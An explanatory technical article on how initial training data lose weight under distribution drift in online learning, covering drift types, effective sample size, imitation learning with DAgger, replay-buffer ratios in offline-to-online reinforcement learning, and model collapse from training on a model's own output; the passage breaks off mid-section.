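# Distribution drift and the diminishing value of initial training data in online learning

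## Learning from a stream whose source can change

In online learning, a predictive model goes into use before all of its training data exist and keeps changing as more data arrive. Typical uses are spam filtering, credit scoring and screening card payments for fraud. Such a system usually starts from a set of labeled examples (the initial data) and collects further examples while it runs (the self-gathered data). Distribution drift is change over time in the process that generates the examples. The initial data can lose value because the self-gathered data come to outnumber them and because drift makes them outdated.

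### The loop

Offline learning, the older approach, trains a model once on a fixed dataset. As *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines it, the whole training set must exist before training starts, and the model makes no predictions until training ends. An online learner instead alternates between predicting and training. At step t, it receives an input xₜ, such as the amount, merchant, country and hour of a card payment, and the current model, Lₜ, predicts a label, here "fraud" or "genuine". The true label yₜ may arrive some time later, and the system can then calculate the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The training algorithm uses the pair (xₜ, yₜ) to update Lₜ to Lₜ₊₁, which handles the next input.

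Some learners use each example once and discard it, so all that remains of the initial data after launch is their effect on the model. Others store past examples and train on them again, so someone has to decide how long to keep using the initial set.

Suppose a bank launches a fraud classifier trained on 10,000 labelled transactions, and the classifier then gathers 1,000 more a day. A real card stream can be much larger. The one in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) held more than 75 million transactions over three years, or roughly 68,000 a day. Fraud detection is a good setting for studying drift, and the paper rates it among the best testbeds for learning algorithms because customers' habits evolve, fraudsters change their strategies, frauds are rare, and investigators check only a small set of transactions in good time.

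Late labels affect the learning loop itself. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) assumes that each label arrives before the next input, and most studies of supervised learning make a similar assumption. In fraud detection, the assumption fails unevenly. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), frauds are labelled quickly, while most genuine payments are labelled only after a fixed period. In a 2015 design for a fraud-detection system, Dal Pozzolo and co-workers describe two sources of labels. Investigators provide a small number because they have time to check only a few alerts. The great majority arrive several days later, after customers have had a chance to report payments they did not make.

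*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy measured on the labelled examples would only lag if label delays were unrelated to the labels and to the model's decisions. When delays do depend on either, the measurement also suffers from selection bias. For example, if a bank learns of its frauds first, its recent labelled data will contain a higher proportion of fraud than its traffic. In the arithmetic below, we ignore this bias and assume that every transaction has a label.

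### What can change

Write P(x, y) for the probability that the source produces input x together with label y. Drift between two dates means that P(x, y) differs between them for at least some x. That definition covers every kind of change and distinguishes none of them, so it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, which the rules of probability allow in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

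In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Different inputs appear, or the same inputs appear at different rates, but the correct label for each input doesn't change. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. One label may become more common, for example, but the inputs typical of each label don't change. In concept change, P(y | x) itself changes, so the correct label for the same input becomes different.

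Gama and colleagues illustrate covariate shift, label shift and concept change with one example, in which someone looking for a flat uses a filter to pick out relevant property news. Covariate shift occurs when the news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, but articles about homes remain relevant. Label shift occurs when a crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday lets. When the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, articles about homes suddenly become irrelevant. This is concept change, the only one of the three that makes the old labels wrong.

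When classes overlap, label shift usually changes P(y | x) too, because by Bayes' rule P(y | x) equals P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). Suppose a burst of small online payments appears in half of all frauds and in 1% of genuine transactions. If 1 transaction in 100 is a fraud, a transaction with such a burst has a 34% probability of being fraudulent. If frauds rise to 4 in 100, that probability rises to 68%. A bank that blocks anything above 50% should now block a payment it used to let through, although neither frauds nor genuine payments look any different. It makes sense to reserve the term "concept change" for cases that the new class frequencies cannot explain, because a bank can correct pure label shift by rescaling the model's outputs but needs new examples to handle a new kind of fraud.

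Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie the choice of factorisation to cause and effect. Where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they expect P(x | y) to stay stable and allow only label shift. Where the inputs determine the label, they allow only covariate shift, and they include card fraud here because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. That classification seems debatable, since a thief with a stolen card causes the odd purchases much as a disease causes a fever. On that reading, the bank should worry about label shift at least as much as covariate shift.

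Covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, and therefore the best decision for a given x, but it can still do harm by moving inputs into regions the initial data does not cover. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" drift, where inputs concentrate on part of the range already seen, from "expansionary" drift, where they enter a new region. If the bank's customers start shopping online more, its initial data on online transactions is still accurate and becomes more useful. If the bank starts issuing cards in another country, the initial data is still accurate but may contain nothing about the new customers.

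Moreno-Torres and colleagues think that shifts in both factors at once are rarer than shifts in just one, and so hard that they "currently consider them impossible to solve". However, *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) notes that real data often contain several types of drift. This is surely true of card fraud, since customers and fraudsters both change their behaviour. "Impossible" is the right word for a model that receives no more labels, but an online learner gets fresh labels, however late, and can learn the new relation from them.

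The terminology varies. "Concept drift" often means any change in P(x, y). According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a change in P(y | x) is usually called "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) instead defines real drift as a change in P(x | y), and Gama and colleagues found "virtual drift" used both for changes that move the decision boundary and for changes that leave the target concept as it was. The distinction between real and virtual drift matters when deciding what to do with old data, because an old example that has become rare is still worth learning from unless its label has become wrong. Žliobaitė therefore goes too far in dropping the distinction on the ground that P(y | x) depends on P(x | y) anyway.

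### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as the distance between its starting point and end point in the stream. Sudden drift has width zero. For example, when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, all readings after the swap come from a new source.

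In gradual drift, the old and new sources overlap. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, simulate this by letting the probability that a new example follows the old rule fall from 1 to 0 over a chosen number of examples. They have in mind cases like a measuring device that begins to fail, at first only occasionally. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single source passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Slow change is hard to recognize at the start, because the first few examples from a new source look just like noise, and a learner should not adapt to a one-off outlier.

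In recurring drift, an old source returns. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports, for example, that fraudsters occasionally retry old attempts to see whether the detection system still catches them. Authors disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* lists seasons as a cause of recurring drift, while *Learning from Data Streams* treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. The answer depends on the model's inputs. If they include the date and there are enough years of data, the model can learn the winter pattern as part of P(y | x). Without the date, the same pattern appears as unexplained change. Widmer and Kubat call such an unseen variable a hidden context. One of their cases is a program for distributing work across a computer cluster. Its only inputs were the lengths of the queues,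 but what counted as a long queue depended on the mix of jobs, which the program had no data on.

Research on the problem is about forty years old. Žliobaitė credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. Their program, STAGGER, learned to identify members of a class by size, colour and shape while the definition of the class changed: first small red objects, then anything green or circular, then anything medium or large. Accuracy dropped after each change and then recovered. Schlimmer and Granger were already concerned with telling whether a wrong prediction came from noise or from a change in the definition. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs (1996) keep a window of recent examples and drop older ones, and one version also stores old rules in case they become useful again. When tested on STAGGER's sequence of definitions, with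 a change after every 40 examples, FLORA2 recovered quickly each time.

### Weighted examples

A learner need not treat all examples alike. It can give each one a weight w, so that an example with w = 0.5 counts half as much in training as one with w = 1. A window amounts to a weight of 1 for recent examples and 0 for the rest, and a decay factor makes weights shrink steadily with age. Uneven weights cost precision, and effective sample size measures how much:

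effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If independent measurements each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)², and a plain average of n measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. If all the weights are equal, n is the actual number of examples.

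On day 10 the bank has 10,000 initial transactions and 10,000 new ones. If it distrusts the initial ones and gives them a weight of 0.1, while the new ones keep a weight of 1, the weights add up to 11,000 and their squares to 10,100. The effective sample size is then about 11,980, against 20,000 with equal weights. The loss is worse when a few examples carry much of the total weight. If 100 transactions out of 10,000 have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 392.

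Effective sample size is only a guide when training a classifier, which is more complicated than taking an average. It also reflects only statistical error, the error from having too few examples. Ten thousand equally weighted transactions have an effective sample size of 10,000 even if they are all outdated. A bank that down-weights old transactions accepts more statistical error in the hope of reducing drift error, the error from using outdated data.

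### Share, relevance and influence

Suppose someone at the bank asks on day 90 whether the initial data still matter. The simplest interpretation is that they want to know what share of the bank's data is initial. The bank can calculate this without knowing anything about fraud. It now has 100,000 transactions, including the initial 10,000, so the share is 10%.

The relevance of the initial data depends on how well they describe the current source, which can't be measured by counting examples. If nothing has drifted, a transaction from before launch is as useful as one from yesterday. If fraudsters switched to a new method on day 2, the initial frauds may be poor guides by day 5, even though the initial data still make up two thirds of the total. Age doesn't reliably indicate relevance either. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* warns against resetting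 a model after virtual drift, since the earlier examples may remain valid and help with current cases. Parts of the initial set can also lose relevance at different rates. Fraudsters deliberately adapt to get past the system, so the bank's initial genuine payments may well stay relevant longer than its initial frauds.

Old data can even become relevant again. Widmer and Kubat cycled through STAGGER's definitions three times and compared FLORA3, which stores old rules, with FLORA2, which does not. Once the definitions began to repeat, FLORA3 readjusted faster in almost all cases. It did worse the first time the third definition appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old rule by mistake.

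Influence is how much the learned model would change if the initial data were different or missing. The simplest model is a single number, an estimate of the fraud rate. Let s be the share of initial data, p₀ the fraud rate in them and p₁ the rate in the self-gathered data. The estimate is s·p₀ + (1 − s)·p₁ with the initial data and p₁ without them. Removing them therefore shifts the estimate by s|p₀ − p₁|, the share times the difference between the two rates. If the initial rate was 1% and the rate since launch has been 2%, the initial data lower the estimate by half a percentage point on day 10 and by a tenth of a point on day 90.

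In a model that averages its data, the initial data's influence on the estimate shrinks as their share of the data shrinks. They also have no influence when they agree perfectly with the new data, but they are still useful then because they reduce the estimate's variance, by half on day 10.

STAGGER behaves somewhat like an average because it keeps running counts of how often each of its rules has succeeded and failed. When Schlimmer and Granger gave it more than four times as much training on each definition, it took considerably longer to recover after a change. They had wanted this result because animals with more training on an old task are also slower to learn a new one. The result is therefore better evidence about learners that keep counts than about learning in general.

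Other models do not necessarily average over the whole set. Suppose 30 of the bank's initial frauds are its only examples of cards cloned at petrol stations. On day 90 they are only 0.03% of the data, but removing them could change the classifier's decision on every cloned card.

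## How the initial data's share shrinks as the learner gathers its own

### The arithmetic without drift

If the source never changes, the initial data lose importance only because other data pile up beside them. Let n₀ be the number of initial examples, k the number gathered per day and t the number of days since launch. Then

share of initial data = n₀ / (n₀ + kt)

With the bank's 10,000 initial transactions and 1,000 new ones a day, the initial data's share is 50% after 10 days, 10% after 90 and 1% after 990. The share falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. How fast it falls depends only on n₀/k, the time the learner needs to gather as much data as it started with. On the much larger card stream that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the share of an initial 10,000 transactions would fall below 50% within four hours and to 1% within 15 days.

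If all examples are equally informative, a small share of the data also adds little to accuracy. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and for an average of n independent measurements it is σ/√n. Dropping a share s of the data multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − s), which is about 1 + s/2 when s is small. On day 990, dropping the initial 10,000 of the bank's 1,000,000 transactions raises the standard error by about 0.5%. If the fraud rate is 1%, the standard error of its estimate rises from 0.00995 to 0.01000 percentage points. Dropping the same transactions would have raised the standard error by 5.4% on day 90 and by 41% on day 10.

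Whenever the bank deletes its initial data, it loses as much data as it gathers in ten days. That is half of all its data on day 10, but only 1% on day 990. The 30 cloned-card frauds are an exception, because ten days of gathering does not make up for losing them.

Bayesian statistics has the same formula. A Bayesian analyst expresses what is believed before the data arrive as a probability distribution, the prior, and then updates it. For a fraud rate, a convenient prior is the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which acts like a + b imaginary transactions of which a were frauds. Let n₀ = a + b. After n real transactions with f frauds, the updated estimate is

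(a + f) / (n₀ + n) = [n₀ / (n₀ + n)] × (prior estimate) + [n / (n₀ + n)] × (observed rate)

A prior worth n₀ observations therefore has weight n₀/(n₀ + n), whether it came from real data or from someone's judgement. Suppose the bank's fraud manager believes the rate is 3% and gives that belief the weight of 10,000 observations, while the rate in the data is 1%. The estimate is 1.2% after 90,000 transactions and 1.02% after 990,000. If the manager had given the belief the weight of 1,000,000 observations, the estimate would still be about 2% after 990,000 transactions. A prior that gives zero probability to any rate below 2% will never produce an estimate below 2%.

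The denominator n₀ + n also applies to new examples. By day 990, one more transaction can move the bank's estimate by only about a millionth. This does no harm while the source stays the same, but it slows recovery if the source changes, as seen in STAGGER.

### Copying an expert

So far, the learner's predictions have not affected which inputs arrive next. But when a robot or game-playing program acts, its action helps determine the next state. The initial data's share still shrinks according to the same formula, but the initial and self-gathered examples are no longer equally informative, even if the environment never changes.

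In imitation learning, for example, the initial data are recordings of an expert performing a task, with the expert's action in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats these as ordinary labelled examples and trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state.

Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert meets, and the task lasts T steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. But a self-steering kart that veers towards the edge of the track receives images that appear in none of the recordings, and its error rate on those could be anything. A first mistake at step t can therefore spoil all T − t remaining steps. Adding up ε(T − t) over every t gives about T²ε/2, so the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning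 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give T²ε as an upper bound on the extra loss compared with the expert, when the loss at each step is at most 1. They also point out that growth is quadratic in some problems, such as predicting a sequence when each prediction is an input to the next, an example they credit to Kääriäinen. There, an error in effect makes all later predictions wrong until another error cancels it. With ε = 0.1%, their formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if each error affected only its own step.

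This is covariate shift caused by the learner's own actions. It does less damage if mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself has a total cost at most uTε above the expert's. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. However, keeping the bound small requires a low error rate in the states the learner reaches, and the learner can use the expert's recordings to lower its error rate only in the states the expert reached.

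Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets labels for the learner's own states:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs this policy and records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set and goes back to step 2.

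After a fixed number of rounds, the designer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, with a probability that falls towards zero. This helps because the first policies are poor and may reach states that a better policy would never visit.

DAgger keeps the expert's original recording throughout training, but the recording's share of the data shrinks. If every round adds a batch as large as the recording, the recording makes up 1/N of the data when there are N batches including the recording, or 5% when there are 20.

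The proof that this works treats each round as a step of online learning. Each new policy's actions produce a batch of states it hasn't trained on yet, and it makes some errors there. Retraining on all the batches so far is a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the strategy's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so it has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. With unlimited samples in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that policy's extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the states gathered. If no policy of the chosen type can fit all those states, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

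Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a human expert supplied the steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15, when the expert's first lap was about 7% of the data. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Behaviour cloning had as much data as DAgger, so the difference between those two must come from which states the data covered.

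In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 examples. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings did not include standing right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but then the expert labelled those states and the next policies learned to get out. They eventually travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the expert share the controls at first, with a probability that halved each round, made little difference (3,030 against 2,980). Learning was much slower when that probability fell by only a tenth each round.

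The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Only 26 of the learner's 154 input features came from its own guesses, so its mistakes couldn't take it far from the initial data.

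More recent theory suggests that behaviour cloning isn't always so fragile. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner uses one policy for all steps, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. For a given number of recorded runs, the reward lost relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, because more runs reduce the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run, and a run with a departure can lose at most T. They show that, without further assumptions, being able to consult the expert during training can't improve on this. In a simulated walking task, the learner's shortfall, relative to the maximum reward, did not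 grow with the length of the run.

The T²ε bound is still true for a given ε, but it can be far too pessimistic. The kart experiment probably fell outside the new theory's assumptions, since its policy was a linear function of the pixels in a 25 × 19 image and probably couldn't reproduce a human's steering. Foster and colleagues also expect that labels for the learner's own states often help in practice, and they consider existing theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain why. But their result weakens the general claim that an expert's recordings become inadequate on long tasks. The initial data may be all the learner needs when it can represent the expert's policy and has enough recordings.

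### One replay buffer or two

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state on request, which is often too expensive. In reinforcement learning, the learner instead receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximise the total. It may still have initial data, called offline data, such as human demonstrations or logs from an older controller. These data consist of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner stores transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains on small batches from it.

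A designer can store the initial and new transitions in one buffer and sample from it uniformly. The initial data's share of each batch then falls automatically, according to the formula above. Alternatively, the designer can keep two buffers and take a fixed proportion of each batch from the initial one. *Cal-QL* (2023) offers both options through one setting, the mixing ratio. A value of 0.25 makes 25% of each batch initial data, and a value of −1 merges the two buffers. According to *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025), Cal-QL and another well-known method, RLPD, both use a fixed 50%.

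With a single buffer, the initial data's share depends on the size of the initial dataset. After 100,000 new transitions, an initial set of 1,000,000 still fills 91% of each batch on average, while a set of 5,000 demonstrations fills less than 5%. A fixed ratio gives both sets the same share, but the weight of each initial example then grows relative to that of a new one as new data accumulates. If the bank drew half of every batch from its initial data, each initial transaction would count as much as 9 new ones on day 90 and 99 on day 990.

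This would be wasteful for estimating an average. If n₀ initial examples get half the weight and m new ones get the other half, the effective sample size is 4n₀m/(n₀ + m), which can never exceed 4n₀. The bank's effective sample size would be 39,600 on day 990 instead of 1,000,000, and a thousand more years of data wouldn't raise it above 40,000. So a fixed ratio makes sense only if the initial data provide something the new data lack. In reinforcement learning they often do, because an untrained policy may go a very long time without earning any reward, whereas a few demonstrations already contain successes.

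In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) compared the two arrangements while developing RLPD, which trains a policy from scratch. When the initial data were a large set of mediocre recordings of simulated walking, a single buffer gave better results at first but then limited improvement, probably because too few of the training examples came from the current policy. Two buffers, each supplying half the batch, also sped up early learning but did not limit the final result. In a test with a simulated hand, where the initial data were just 22 human demonstrations, the fixed ratio improved exploration in a pen-spinning task by keeping successful examples in the batches. In a door-opening task, both arrangements explored equally well, but the fixed ratio made the results less variable.

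The exact ratio mattered less. Using 25% initial data slightly improved the final result in one walking task, but it slowed learning and made it less consistent where rewards were rare. Ball and colleagues chose 50% as the best compromise. Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods. Sampling alone can't explain this result, since RLPD also uses an ensemble of networks and a normalisation step that keeps the networks' estimates from growing without limit. Without that normalisation, the policy made no progress on any of the hand tasks with only the 22 demonstrations.

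A fixed ratio also does not account for which initial transitions are worth replaying. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for this, because a transition that was very useful for training an early policy may be redundant for a later one. The paper proposes choosing transitions actively instead of at random.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure the value of initial data by how much new experience the data save. For environments with a certain linear structure, they calculate how many new episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. That number depends on which relevant situations the initial data leave uncovered. Their algorithm focuses its exploration on those situations, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee the same result with fewer episodes,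 apart from factors involving the episode length. On this view, a million recordings of the same manoeuvre are worth little more than a few, while a small set with wide coverage can save a great deal of exploration. That saving remains even when the set has become a tiny share of the data.

### Discarding the initial data

Many systems first train a policy on the initial data alone and then fine-tune it with new experience. In principle, they could delete the initial data once fine-tuning begins, since the network's weights already hold much of what it learned from them. Until recently, deleting the data usually gave poor results.

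The problem lies mainly in the Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. While it trains on a fixed dataset, the learner can't try an untested action to see whether it is any good. So several common methods are deliberately pessimistic and assign low values to actions that the data do not contain. When the policy starts to act, it soon meets unfamiliar situations. The Q-function then trains towards a target of the form

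r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next step. If the next step is unfamiliar, its value is too low, and training passes the error back to the step before. A method that remains pessimistic during fine-tuning keeps pushing the values down further.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call this a "downward spiral". In a simulated kitchen task, two standard methods fell to a success rate of nearly 0% after losing access to the initial data, and never recovered. A third, Cal-QL, fell, recovered, and then struggled to improve on its starting point. All three worked as intended when they kept the initial data. The researchers also ran Cal-QL with 0%, 5%, 10% and 25% initial data in each batch. The smaller the share,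 the worse the Q-function fitted the initial data, although it fitted the new data well in every case. By the time the Q-values recovered, the policy had lost what it had learned.

Their remedy, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), first runs the pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps without any training and stores these steps in an empty buffer. A standard method without pessimism then fine-tunes both the policy and the Q-function without using the initial data again. In simulation, WSRL learned faster than methods that kept all the initial data, or about as fast, and usually ended up with better policies. Its results became worse or more erratic without the 5,000 steps. Filling the buffer with 5,000 transitions from the initial dataset instead was also less effective, so the benefit came from the pre-trained policy's fresh experience and not just from having data in the buffer.

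Zhou and colleagues also tried WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The initial data were about 17,000 transitions. The pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, WSRL succeeded in all 20. *SERL* (2024), robot-learning software built on RLPD that takes half of each batch from prior data, succeeded in none of the 20 after 50 minutes. The comparison is limited evidence about the effect of discarding data, because WSRL started from a pre-trained policy and SERL did not, but it is good evidence that initial data can have a large influence even when their share is zero. In the simulated kitchen tasks, WSRL did much worse when it started with an untrained policy, so the pre-trained weights must have preserved something useful from the discarded data.

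Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, discard the pre-trained Q-function as well. They took a pre-trained policy that scored 48 on a simulated running task and fine-tuned it with different Q-functions. One was trained on the initial data, and three came from ordinary online training, at points where the accompanying policies scored 12, 42 and 52. All three from online training led to faster improvement and higher final scores than the one trained on the initial data, although performance dropped early on with the one from the policy that scored 12. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the Q-function from the initial data still undervalued unfamiliar actions, so the initial data had produced a harmful bias along with a useful policy.

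Their method, PORL, therefore keeps only the policy. Before the policy starts to change, it acts for a while with occasional random actions, and a new Q-function learns from the results, with 16 updates per step. Because PORL doesn't need a pre-trained Q-function, it can also fine-tune a policy from behaviour cloning, which doesn't produce one. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues found that dropping the initial data during fine-tuning generally raised average scores but made them more variable. PORL did not work in two tasks where the pre-trained policy was very weak, and they recommend methods like RLPD for such cases.

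Retaining the initial data therefore helps early in fine-tuning but can hinder learning later. Early on, new experience is scarce and comes from a narrow range of situations, and the initial data stop the Q-function from forgetting everything else. Later, the policy may be much better than whatever produced the initial data, and a learner that still takes half of each batch from them does half its training on worse behaviour. Zhou and colleagues found that Cal-QL with the initial data improved more slowly than RLPD, which starts from scratch. Both methods drew half of each batch from the initial data, so retention alone can't explain the difference. Cal-QL's pessimism must be at least part of the reason, so its slow progress shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much retention hinders learning.

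Li and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether to retain the data. They compare the average reward of the pre-trained policy with that of the recorded runs it trained on. If the policy does better, fine-tuning should protect the policy, for instance with a warm-up like WSRL's. If the policy does worse, fine-tuning should keep using the data, because the data contain something the policy failed to learn. They tested the rule in 63 settings, combining 21 task-dataset pairs with three ways of pre-training. In each setting, they compared the best of two methods that protect the policy with the best of two that retain the data.

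| Pre-trained policy compared with its data | Settings | Protecting the policy was better | No clear difference | Retaining the data was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About the same | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule made the right choice in 45 settings and the wrong one in 3. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always retaining the data in 25, so comparing the rewards is clearly informative. The comparison helps little when the policy and the data are about equally good, but then the choice usually matters less.

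In 13 of the 23 settings where the pre-trained policy was worse than its data, resetting the network to random weights and retraining it with the initial data in half of each batch worked better than continuing from the pre-trained weights. This typically happened with near-expert recordings in tasks where rewards are rare. Such recordings can remain valuable however much data the learner has gathered since, especially if it still can't match them.

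All 63 settings are simulations in which the environment stays the same, so differences in the value of the initial data came from how well the learner had absorbed it and how much the learner's own behaviour had since changed.

### Human games in Go

Go is an extreme case, since its rules never change and a program can generate as many games as its computers allow. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Its developers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

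That network never learned from its own games, so it shows the limits of the human data alone. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for a learner that gathers its own data, because it trained first on human games and then improved by playing against itself. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play and beat Master by 89 games to 11. The match shows that human games weren't needed to reach that level. They may have held Master back, but the match doesn't isolate their effect, since Master also used hand-designed input features and a different way of evaluating positions.

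AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its own most recent 500,000 games, so its early games dropped out of the training data. By the end of the 40 days, those 500,000 were less than 2% of the games it had played. The early games followed the same rules but came from a much weaker player.

A game-playing program can safely discard a lot of data when new games are easy to generate and the rules determine the winner of each one. A robot wears out as it practises, and a bank has to wait for its customers to report fraud, so the initial data is more worth keeping in both cases.

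## When the learner's own decisions shape its new data

A model that trains on text it wrote has no outside check like the rules of Go, so its mistakes become part of its training data. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse", a term that *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) credits to Shumailov and colleagues (2023). Other learners affect their data less directly. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a risk score can change the behaviour it predicts. In all these cases, the initial data can still have a large influence long after they have become a tiny share of the total.

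### Estimating an average from a model's own output

Take a model with a single unknown number. Some quantity has an unknown mean μ and a known variance σ². The initial data are n real measurements, and their average is

m₁ = μ + e₁

where e₁ is the sampling error, with variance V = σ²/n. The first model is a normal distribution centred on m₁. It generates n artificial measurements, the next model learns its mean from them, and so on.

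If each generation's data replace the last, the second average is m₂ = m₁ + e₂, where e₂ is a new sampling error that also has variance V. After G generations,

m_G = μ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_G

and the variance is G × V. The estimate follows a random walk, with nothing to pull it back towards μ.

Now suppose the data accumulate. When generation G begins, there are already G − 1 batches with an overall average of m_(G−1), and the new batch has an average of m_(G−1) + e_G. Therefore

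m_G = [(G − 1) × m_(G−1) + m_(G−1) + e_G] / G = m_(G−1) + e_G/G

Each new error moves the estimate by only 1/G of its size. The errors are independent, so the variance is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, but never reaches it. After 100 generations, the variance is 100V with replacement and 1.63V with accumulation. It would be 0.01V if all 100 batches were real.

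By then the initial data's share has fallen to 1/G, or 1%, but their sampling error e₁ still has a coefficient of 1. If a faulty instrument had added 5 to every initial measurement, every later estimate would be 5 too high. Each real transaction gave the bank independent evidence about its fraud rate, but the artificial measurements contain no new information about μ because they only repeat what the model learned from the initial data, with added noise.

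A larger artificial dataset has less noise, so a designer could replace the old data with ever larger batches. If generation i has i × n examples, all from the latest model, it adds error with variance V/i. The total variance is V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, but only logarithmically, and reaches about 5.2V after 100 generations. Batches of i² × n examples would keep the total variance below 1.645V, but the hundredth batch would be 10,000 times as large as the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also treats recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters, and finds that the sample size must grow even faster if the estimator is biased.

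### Replacement and accumulation in practice

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression, where each model generates new labels for the same inputs. They then tested replacement and accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The initial data were TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch on either the new stories alone (replacement) or all the stories so far (accumulation).

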